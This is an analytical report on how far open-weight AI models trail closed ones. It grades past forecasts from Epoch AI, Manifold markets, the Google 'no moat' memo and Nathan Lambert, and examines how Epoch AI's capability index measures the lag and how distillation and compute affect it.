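State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this forecast as a hit because R1 outperformed o1 on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH-500) and on repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified). DeepSeek reported these results itself, according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. The grade is fair for mathematics and coding but would be harder to defend for reasoning in general, since the January version of R1 scored below even o1-preview on SimpleBench and WeirdML. The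 forecast came without a probability, but the report does not usually make safe predictions. Only 33 of the 69 graded since 2018 were full hits.

Traders on Manifold had more trouble agreeing on the target. The title of Manifold's *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat* refers to o1, but the market's creator later specified o1-preview in the rules. One trader, who had bet on the full o1, objected that this was "a substantial change from one model to a different model". The creator also changed the performance test, which at first required an open model to win on any two widely recognised benchmarks. After a trader pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B already did so on MGSM and DROP, which test multilingual arithmetic and reading comprehension, the creator limited the test to benchmarks on which o1-preview was leading.

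R1 appears to have met the amended test more than two months before the deadline. It clearly beat o1-preview in Epoch AI's mathematics tests, and its licence allows commercial use. Manifold's question *By the end of Q3 2025 will an open source model beat* gave open models until 30 September 2025 and accepted a win over either version of o1. The market probability in September 2024 was 76%, which would give a good Brier score of 0.12 if the question resolved Yes because of R1. Only three people had traded on it, though, so this is weak evidence that traders in general expected a model like R1.

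The *State of AI Report* also predicted in 2025 that a major lab would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* defined a strong hit as a major frontier lab releasing or promising a frontier or near-frontier open model and explicitly presenting the decision as a matter of US competitiveness, policy access or national strategy. The report later recorded a hit, citing open releases by Poolside and Nvidia, a commitment from the start-up Reflection, and support for open weights from major labs. This evidence does not clearly meet the strong standard, because it combines releases from some companies with advocacy from others. Manifold traders had given the same prediction a 15% chance, and whether they were badly wrong depends on which standard the judge applies.

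### Forecasts for the end of 2025 and later

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." Manifold hosted a prediction market titled *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* For it to resolve Yes, its judge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, would need to find it "decisively clear" that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. In early December 2025, the market's 403 traders gave it a 2% chance of resolving Yes at the end of that month.

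Several traders thought 2% was too low, because open models such as R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking offered similar performance for much less money. However, under the rules, open models could win only by filling the leaderboards with closed models far behind, or by receiving most business spending on running AI. A cheaper model can satisfy many users without receiving most of the spending, partly because each use adds less to the total. The 2% figure was therefore consistent with open models being very good value.

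Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, is an easier target. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* resolves Yes if, by the end of 2026, a model with downloadable weights wins in just one major benchmark category where Opus 4.5 led, or is clearly better overall. The market's probability was 75% with six traders and 86% with fourteen. Epoch AI's index supports a Yes, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 against 149.89 for Opus 4.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the market's rules don't require a large lead.

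*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) includes a forecast of the lag itself for 2027. Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about 2027 and 2030. His definition of the delay amounts to the backward-looking lag on the day the best open model comes out, judged by average scores across a diverse range of benchmarks.

His background figure doesn't fit that definition. He puts the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B at 24 months and calls this "fairly consistent" since GPT-2. But the interval was sixteen months, and the backward-looking lag at Llama's release was only one to two and a half months, so readers who started from 24 months were likely to guess too high.

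Carlini (2025) found wide ranges and opposing arguments in the answers. One respondent expected open models to catch up because progress in closed models was slowing. Another thought they would struggle if future gains came from "inference", the computation a model uses while answering, because those gains would require more computing power. The release of R1 had just shown that open developers could build a reasoning model of that kind, but one release wasn't enough to show who would benefit in the long run.

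A copy of the question, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, gives an expected delay of 9.3 months in 2027. Traders put a 50% chance on more than 6 months and 26% on more than 12, so the small chance of a very long delay pulls up the average. They give 2% to more than 48 months, which is practically impossible. Closed models first reached Llama 3.1 405B's level in about May 2024, so even an open model no better than Llama would be less than 44 months behind at the end of 2027. Only two people have traded, and nobody has corrected the error. A separate Manifold market with sixteen traders gives a 75% chance that open models will "remain at least one year behind", but it has no written criteria, so its traders may be predicting a different kind of lag.

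*Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, sets a much higher bar for 2027. An open model must hold first place alone on a major aggregate leaderboard for at least 91 days, a quarter of the year, with tied days counting as half. Counting days keeps a lucky release from deciding the answer, as it could if the ranking were checked on a single date. In mid-2026, FutureSearch put the probability at 13%.

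At that time, no open model had held first place alone on such a leaderboard. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's WebDev board in July 2026, but that board covers only web development. FutureSearch gave a 35–45% chance that an open model would briefly take an overall lead in 2027. Its final forecast of 13% therefore implies about a one-in-three chance that an open model that took the lead would keep it long enough. Leads typically last about seven weeks, so open models would probably need to take first place at least twice.

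## Analysts' forecasts that the lag would shrink, hold or grow

Analysts of open models have argued mostly about how the lag would change and why, usually without giving probabilities. In late 2024 Epoch AI expected the lag to shrink quickly. It did, but because of Chinese companies rather than Meta, the obvious candidate at the time. A Google engineer had predicted in 2023 that open models would overtake closed ones, which has not happened. In early 2026 Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, expected the lag to hold roughly steady, but by the middle of the year he expected closed models to pull further ahead.

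### Epoch AI's forecast of November 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 report *How far behind are open models?* compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018, according to TIME. Ben Cottier, who led the work, put the lag at about one year. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

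The report's best-known example was Llama 3.1 405B, which took sixteen months to match GPT-4. Open developers took just as long to match GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, compared with $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4 and $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ for Nvidia's Nemotron, which had fallen just short a month earlier. In 2024, then, open developers caught up with GPT-4 by using as much compute as OpenAI had.

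Few companies could afford to train a leading model and then give it away. Meta could because, as Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024, selling access to models was not its business. Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, according to Özcan and colleagues. TIME wrote that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, with open weights.

Meta did release Llama 4 openly in 2025, but the model fell short of expectations. DeepSeek's R1 had already narrowed the gap in January, catching up in mathematics with a new training method and a fairly small budget rather than the very large one the forecast depended on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, though the o1 figure is a guess.

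There was a hint of this in October 2024, a month before Epoch AI's report, when the Chinese benchmarking team SuperCLUE found that Chinese open models already led foreign ones, according to ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*. SuperCLUE tests understanding of Chinese, which probably favoured Chinese models, so it was reasonable to treat the result cautiously.

According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), by February 2026 every open model that people compared with the closed frontier came from China, whereas a year earlier almost all had been Llamas. The main American open release of 2025 was OpenAI's gpt-oss in August, the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta reportedly discussed dropping the largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and later said only that it would "eventually" offer open versions of its next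 generation.

Epoch AI correctly forecast that the lag would shrink. Its later estimates are three months in October 2025 and four months for 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the gap narrowed after January 2025. The fall from twelve months to three probably overstates the change, because Epoch AI switched from separate benchmarks to its capability index between those two estimates.

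Measurements disagree on whether the lag kept shrinking after R1. *How far behind are open models?*, the 2026 study, finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked in December 2024 and had fallen to about two to three and a half months by mid-2026. Both put the lag below a year, so the forecast holds for 2025 by either measure.

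### The Google memo of 2023

The earliest and boldest forecast comes from a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in early April 2023. The memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, and that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" closed models unless the companies changed course. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as its author.

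Sernau's argument began with the March 2023 leak of the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which hobbyists then began improving with a technique called LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to them. Training these adjustments cost about $100 and took less than a day. They can be stacked, so one person's improvement in dialogue adds to another's in reasoning, whereas a company that trains a giant model from scratch discards such improvements each time. Sernau concluded that many people quickly improving small models would beat a few companies slowly building large ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

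His evidence came mostly from ordinary conversations with the models. In one test, users compared ChatGPT with Koala, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference. Another open model came within a few points of ChatGPT in human preference. But in casual conversation, people rarely ask questions that a very good model answers better than a good one. On Epoch AI's index, which includes much harder tests, Meta's model of the same size as Koala was still far below GPT-4 that July.

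When they published the memo, Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that he thought the memo was real but its conclusions were wrong, according to techyes.

The sceptics have been right so far. The open models that caught up were very large. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the investor Tunguz dates to 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 200 times as many as Koala. Customers also kept paying for closed models. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding tool, Claude Code, in May 2025. Sernau was right that technical secrets would not stay secret for long. His central forecast can't be scored as wrong, because "eventually" has no deadline, but open models did not advance through the mechanism he proposed.

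*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a newer version of the argument, which is that each extra dollar spent on training buys less advantage over open competitors. It cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that a frontier training run cost about $100 million and would reach $5–10 billion by 2025–2026. Diminishing returns could explain why a big spending advantage produces only a modest lead, but they don't imply that the lead will disappear.

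### Perpetual catch-up, or catching up twice as fast

Lambert works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In February 2026 he estimated that the lag was about six months and steady. He thought the most likely outcome "by far" was that the best open models would continue to trail by six to nine months. He observed that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open developers always have more to catch up on, even though a new open model sets off talk of convergence every four to six months.

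He was also surprised that the lag was so short. He would have expected it to grow, because the leading American companies have far more computing power, purchased data and user data. By the middle of the year, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expected American closed labs to move clearly ahead.

SemiAnalysis looked at the same history in August 2026 and found open models catching up faster each time. It divides the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that opened the era:

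| Era | Closed model to match | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks using tools) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, alternative | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The catch-up time roughly halves from era to era, but three eras give only two comparisons, and the second depends on which closed model is used. If the count starts from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, the second drop is about 30% rather than nearly half. The first era's catch-up time also looks too long, because SemiAnalysis tested only some of the open models from 2023 and 2024.

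A more important limit is that these are times to match the *first* model of an era. While open developers were working to match Opus 4.5, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Open models can therefore match each era's first model sooner while the newest closed model stays just as far ahead, so Lambert and SemiAnalysis could both be right.

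Safety testing at closed labs, an explanation SemiAnalysis also considers, can't account for the recent fall in the measured lag. The lag is counted from a model's public release, so it looks shorter when a company holds a finished model back for longer. But OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, while Anthropic held Claude Fable 5 for at most about 114 days, assuming training ended no earlier than mid-February 2026. A shorter delay would lengthen the measured lag.

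### Ten times less compute

Lambert's surprise is easy to put into numbers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of the main Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), put together, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records. If a lab with a tenth of the compute used it exactly as Anthropic used the same amount in the past, it would trail by the time Anthropic's spending takes to grow tenfold:

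$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log 10}{\log 4} \approx 1.66 \text{ years, or about 20 months}$$

The lag on Epoch AI's index in 2026 is four months, which at fourfold annual growth corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only $4^{4/12} \approx 1.6$ times. Open developers therefore seem to be getting about six times as much out of each unit of compute as this simple model predicts. The calculation is crude, partly because much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, but it shows roughly how large an effect the other causes must have.

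Heavier spending need not widen the gap. Lambert suggests that capability may rise with the logarithm of compute. If so, the gap depends on the ratio between labs' compute, and a tenfold advantage is worth the same number of points whether the smaller lab spends $10 million or $1 billion. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap between American and Chinese labs hasn't changed much because their compute ratio hasn't either.

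Better ideas could make up for having less compute, and DeepSeek has produced several that save a lot of it. But labs also need compute to test ideas, and they use most of their compute for experiments. The largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

Copying an advance usually takes fewer resources than making it. A small academic team got close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, scoring 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold's 90%. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps open developers enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage, because closed labs can also copy open developers, and more easily when the methods and weights are public.

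Copying also takes time. If a new training run lasts three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a lab that learned everything about a closed model on release day would still finish three months behind. The smallest lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?* is only 2.2 months, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek almost certainly started work before Sonnet 4.6 was released.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is much less sure about the longer term. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese chipmakers are behind. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Smuggled chips and rented cloud computers help to narrow the gap. Tang Jie,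 a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

### How much distillation contributes

People now use "distillation" to mean training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale in February 2026. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives figures of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, in campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

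Lambert estimates that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in training Olmo 3, so the exchanges contained easily enough to improve a model. DeepSeek's share, however, was too small to matter much.

How much a small model gains from distillation depends heavily on the skill. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into several smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 84%, compared with R1's 97%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 34%, compared with R1's 72% and the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn from a stronger one how to solve a familiar type of problem, but it can't absorb nearly as much knowledge.

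Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the compute needed across a broad range of skills severalfold, though probably not tenfold. That would explain much of the sixfold discrepancy above. Its evidence is thin and partly indirect. For example, voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, which suggests that a smaller model can retain most of a larger one's quality.

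The main objection is that distillation only gets a model started. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, a company that also distils. He argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use at that stage. DeepSeek successfully trained one version of R1 without any example answers to start from, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd.

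If American companies cut off access completely, Beren expects Chinese labs to pay human experts for examples, as American labs already do. The blog Interconnected likewise predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs that lack a large technology company's data.

Labs could also learn from open models. The American start-up Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs.

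Zhipu is not on Anthropic's list, yet its GLM-5 was the leading Chinese open model in the same month. Heavy distillation from Claude was therefore probably not necessary to lead the open field. This evidence is weak, because Zhipu may have learned from other American models or Anthropic may have failed to detect its distillation from Claude.

Nobody has measured how many months distillation cuts from the lag, and Lambert doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months. The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without a closed model's outputs, but few organisations can afford to do so at the necessary scale. A less direct test would come if closed labs kept their best models private for a long period. If distillation is decisive, the lag should then jump.

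### Rival labs, user data and the price of openness

R1's success influenced other Chinese companies. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Lambert thinks Chinese labs benefit from openly building on one another's work, while American researchers pass on secrets in private conversation. Competition also makes a weak release from one lab matter less, since another lab will probably release a better model soon. Three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed a model of similar size.

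With so many open models available, only a few attract many users, and Lambert expects some developers to move into niches or change their business. Labs competing for attention also have a reason to focus on well-known benchmarks, which can make the lag look shorter than it is in everyday use.

Interconnects expects feedback from users to give closed labs their first clear technical lead, possibly through continuous training on it. When a programmer rejects a change that Claude Code suggests, for example, Anthropic can learn something about what programmers want. Developers of open models miss much of this feedback because other companies can run their models. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and the models' developers may not see any of them.

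Results from SemiAnalysis are consistent with this idea but don't confirm it. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's set of tests, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to benchmarks being a poor guide to real work. No published comparison separates the effect of user feedback from the effects of product quality or weak benchmarks.

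Data for new kinds of work could have a similar effect. Labs train models in simulated workplaces called environments, and the leading American labs pay enormous sums for new ones. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that trailing labs buy them later at a steep discount, which keeps open models behind, but not far behind, wherever such environments exist. He expects open models to do well in coding, where examples are public, and to struggle in accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are mostly private.

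The lag also depends on whether capable labs keep releasing their models' weights. Releasing weights lets competitors sell access to a model its developer paid to train. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek did the same, the open-weight lag would grow immediately, even if Chinese models had fallen no further behind American ones.

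### Forecasts that are still open

Several of these predictions have not been tested yet. Few included a precise measure, so the last column gives a result that would reasonably count against each one.

| Forecast | Made | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert: open models most likely trail by six to nine months | February 2026 | A lag that stays outside that range on most broad tests |
| Epoch AI: the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much in two to three years | April 2026 | Chinese models consistently one or two months behind by 2028 |
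| Interconnects: Chinese open labs meet funding trouble, perhaps in late 2026, and their progress changes 3–9 months later | Mid-2026 | Easy fundraising through 2027, or a funding squeeze with no effect on models |
| Interconnects: the US slowly regains ground in the adoption of open models from early 2027 | Mid-2026 | A Chinese share of downloads and use that is still rising in late 2027 |
| Interconnects: changes to distillation will not decide the balance | Mid-2026 | A sharp, lasting rise in the lag after closed labs cut off access |
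| Extension of the SemiAnalysis pattern: catch-up time halves again | August 2026 | Open models needing more than about three months to match the next era's first model |

How Lambert's February forecast compares with the measured lag depends on the measure. The lag on Epoch AI's index averaged four months in 2026, which is below his range. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions, which is at or above the top of his range. Lambert thinks the popular indexes make open models look better than they are, so he would probably give more weight to the second figure, but he did not name a test that would settle the question.

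## The lag on Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI has used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. It first estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, then a lag of four months for January to May 2026. Both estimates treat near-ties as ties. Without that allowance, the 2026 figure rises to six months, which is probably the better estimate.

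### How Epoch AI calculates the lag

Epoch AI's 2026 figure of four months is the average lag over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

Epoch AI uses a technique called the bootstrap to estimate how far off its scores might be, which it needs to know to judge what counts as significantly better. It draws benchmark results at random from the full set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the index to this new set. Repeating this many times gives every model a spread of possible scores.

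An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these refits:

$$\Pr(C_{\text{open}} > C_{\text{closed}}) \geq 0.05$$

This rule is lenient, since an open model that loses 94% of the time still counts as level. It also favours models with few test results, because a wide spread makes an occasional win more likely. Epoch AI limits this problem by scoring only models with results from at least four benchmarks.

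The comparison has to be made within each refit, because overlap between the models' separate ranges can make a tie look more plausible than it is. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.60, with a range of 148.44 to 159.28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in the same week of April 2026, scores 159.35, with a range of 155.79 to 167.47. These ranges overlap, but a refit that gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 159 is likely to give GPT-5.5 Pro a score well above that. Most recent models have ranges that extend much further up than down, probably because many refits stretch the top of the scale and raise all the strong models together.

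### Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro

Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. The first closed model to score higher was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.45. The previous record among closed models was 150.21, set by GPT-5 Pro on 7 October. With no allowance for noise, Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind on its release day.

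Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by only 1.85 points, however, so Kimi K2.6 very likely scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. If so, the two models count as level, and the lag is measured from the day a clearly better closed model took the lead. OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19), on 11 December, which cuts the lag to 130 days.

GPT-5.2 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by 2.59 points, and it is harder to tell whether that gap should count as a tie. If these two models also count as tied, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89), and falls to 74 days. The lag drops in large steps because each tie removes the whole period in which a closed model held the top score.

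### What the 5% rule does to the average

A fixed allowance of two points can roughly stand in for the 5% rule. The right allowance differs from pair to pair, but two points is plausible. In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new scoring method that directly estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Astra leads by about three points, which was enough to rule out a tie in this case.

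The table applies this allowance to the three open models that led between January and May 2026. Each cell shows the lag on the model's first and last days in the lead, and the closed model the lag is measured from.

| Best open model | Days in the lead | Lag with no allowance | Lag with a two-point allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (146.46) | 1–26 January | 260–285 days (o3) | 147–172 days (GPT-5) |
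| Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | 27 January–19 April | 173–255 days (GPT-5) | 70–152 days (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 20 April–28 May | 153–191 days (Gemini 3 Pro) | 130–168 days (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Average over 148 days | | 213 days (7.0 months) | 130 days (4.3 months) |

The right-hand average matches Epoch AI's figure of four months, but the left-hand average is a month longer than Epoch AI's six, so the reconstruction isn't exact. GLM-5.1, which Zhipu released on 7 April, isn't labelled as open or closed in Epoch AI's data, but counting it as open would change neither column.

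The lag measurement should allow for noise because otherwise a meaningless difference in score can add two months. Kimi K2.5 scores 0.09 points more than OpenAI's o3-pro. If it had scored 0.1 points less, its lag with no allowance would have been 58 days longer, because it would have run from o3-pro's release in June 2025 instead of GPT-5's in August.

But the 5% rule corrects for noise in only one direction. It allows for the possibility that an open model with a slightly lower score is really level with a closed one, but not for the possibility that an open model with an equal score is really slightly behind. The rule can therefore shorten the estimated lag but not lengthen it, so four months is best treated as a low estimate. The six-month figure uses each model's most likely score and is a better central estimate, even though chance affects it more.

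### Why three months and four months don't make a trend

The two figures are not precise enough to show that the lag widened from three months to four. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was, more precisely, 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and four months is well inside that interval. The score gaps are just as hard to tell apart. The earlier gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14, and the later one was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

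Epoch AI also changed its method between the two estimates. In October 2025 it plotted the best closed and best open scores over time, measured the time between the two lines at each score, and averaged over scores. The 2026 method averages over days instead, so it includes the lag's growth between open releases, which the earlier method left out. Kimi K2.5 fell 82 days further behind while it was the best open model, and the 2026 average includes all of that growth. The new method could therefore have given a longer lag even if nothing about the models had changed.

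The index had also changed. The October 2025 edition scored each setting of a model separately, such as GPT-5 with medium and with high reasoning effort, while the May 2026 edition gives most models a single score. GPT-5 led o3 by about 6 points in the first edition and by 2.7 in the second. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, rose from 134.84 to 140.60. At the closed frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that increase equals about five months of progress.

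Epoch AI also scores some open models late. In the October 2025 edition, the best open model was DeepSeek's R1 update from May, about 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned at the time that this gap was probably too large because it didn't have enough results for newer open models. By May 2026, it had scored Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 at 145.81. In the May 2026 edition, the gap at the end of October 2025 is 4.4 points.

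These revisions continue. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that it now includes seven new ones. Bogaart and colleagues note that the scoring method adopted in November moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. A one-point change in score is small, but the Kimi K2.5 example shows that even a tenth of a point can sometimes move a lag by two months.

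The next table uses the daily method and the May 2026 scores for both periods, which makes the comparison fairer. The earlier period starts on 23 July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came out.

| Period | Average lag, no allowance | Average lag, two-point allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 to 31 October 2025 | 4.0 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 7.0 months | 4.3 months |

On this basis the lag grew by more than two-thirds. The starting date makes the earlier period look good, since it leaves out the long wait for an open model as capable as GPT-4. Still, the result agrees with the 17-benchmark study, *How far behind are open models?*

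A lag measured over five months also depends heavily on which releases fall in that window. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, seven weeks after Epoch AI's window closed. The day before, the best open model in the data that Epoch AI used in September was GLM-5.2, which scored 152.02. Closed models had passed that score 239 days earlier. Kimi K3 scores 157.33, which closed models first passed on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. With no allowance for noise, Kimi K3's release cut the lag from nearly eight months to just over four (133 days).

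### How a lag of a year became three months

In 2024 Epoch AI used separate benchmarks to estimate the lag at about a year. Its later estimate of three months covers a period that includes 2023 and 2024, but both estimates can be right because they average over different things.

The later period also includes most of 2025, when open models such as R1 caught up quickly. But the main reason is that the October 2025 method averages over scores. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and no closed model in the May 2026 data scored higher until Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, so the closed line on a chart stays flat for eleven months after GPT-4's release and then rises.

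A horizontal measurement at a score of 126 includes the whole wait for an open model to match GPT-4. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up after about 14 months, because its score was only one point lower than GPT-4's and the difference wasn't significant. At a score of 127, the measurement starts from Gemini 1.5 Pro instead, and Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in just over five months. The long wait for an open GPT-4 covers such a narrow range of scores that it barely affects the average lag across scores.

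In the May 2026 scores, the horizontal gap between closed and open models averages 3.7 months over the range from GPT-4's score to Qwen3-235B's, even with no allowance for noise. Most of that range lies above a score of 129, where open models usually followed closed ones within about five months.

A three-month average would therefore have badly misled someone waiting in March 2023 for an open-weight model to match GPT-4. It is more useful for estimating how long open models take to match a typical step in capability when closed models are improving steadily.

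### Closed models that outsiders can't use

All these figures leave out closed models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that the leading labs don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low, both because of these unreleased models and because open models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions.

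The lag depends on the starting date, and Anthropic's models from the spring of 2026 are an example. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software, and withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The closed record holders in Epoch AI's September data include Fable 5 (162.48) but not Mythos Preview.

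Suppose an open model reaches Fable 5's level four months after Fable 5's release, and Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. The lag would be about six months if counted from Mythos Preview's limited release, and up to nearly eight if counted from the end of Fable 5's training, which was at most 114 days before its release. If the delay between training and release were as long as GPT-4's 218 days, a four-month lag would become eleven months.

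Open developers don't release their models on the day they finish them either. A comparison of finished models has to allow for both delays:

$$\text{lag between finished models} = \text{lag between releases} + d_{\text{closed}} - d_{\text{open}}$$

Here each $d$ is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If closed labs and open developers both wait three months, the delays cancel out, and the gap between release dates equals the closed labs' technical lead. The published lag understates that lead only if closed labs hold their models longer than open developers do.

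The best date to measure the lag from depends on the question. Release dates suit a customer choosing between models. The organisations that received Mythos Preview need to know the time from April until anyone can download an equally capable model, because that is how long they have to fix their software before attackers can use such a model freely. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index than on its general one.

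Competition limits how much one company's caution can affect the published lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and it scores 161.71 in the September data, less than a point below Fable 5. The lag for an open model that scores 161 would therefore be measured from April, whatever Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5 on the general index, its restricted release changes the lag by more than a few weeks only for open models that score between 161.71 and 162.48.

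Limited releases of models that don't set a record don't affect the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. It scores 166, below the 169 that other closed models had already reached, so the frontier is the same whichever date is used.

Adding a stronger closed model doesn't change the current lag either, only the score gap. On 28 May the best open model was Kimi K2.6, and closed models had passed its level in late 2025. Including Mythos Preview wouldn't change that date. If it had Fable 5's score, including it would leave the four-month average lag unchanged and raise the average score gap of 8 points by less than one point. The same is true of public releases. When Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 on 9 November 2026, the score gap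 immediately grew by five points, while the lag kept growing by one day each day.

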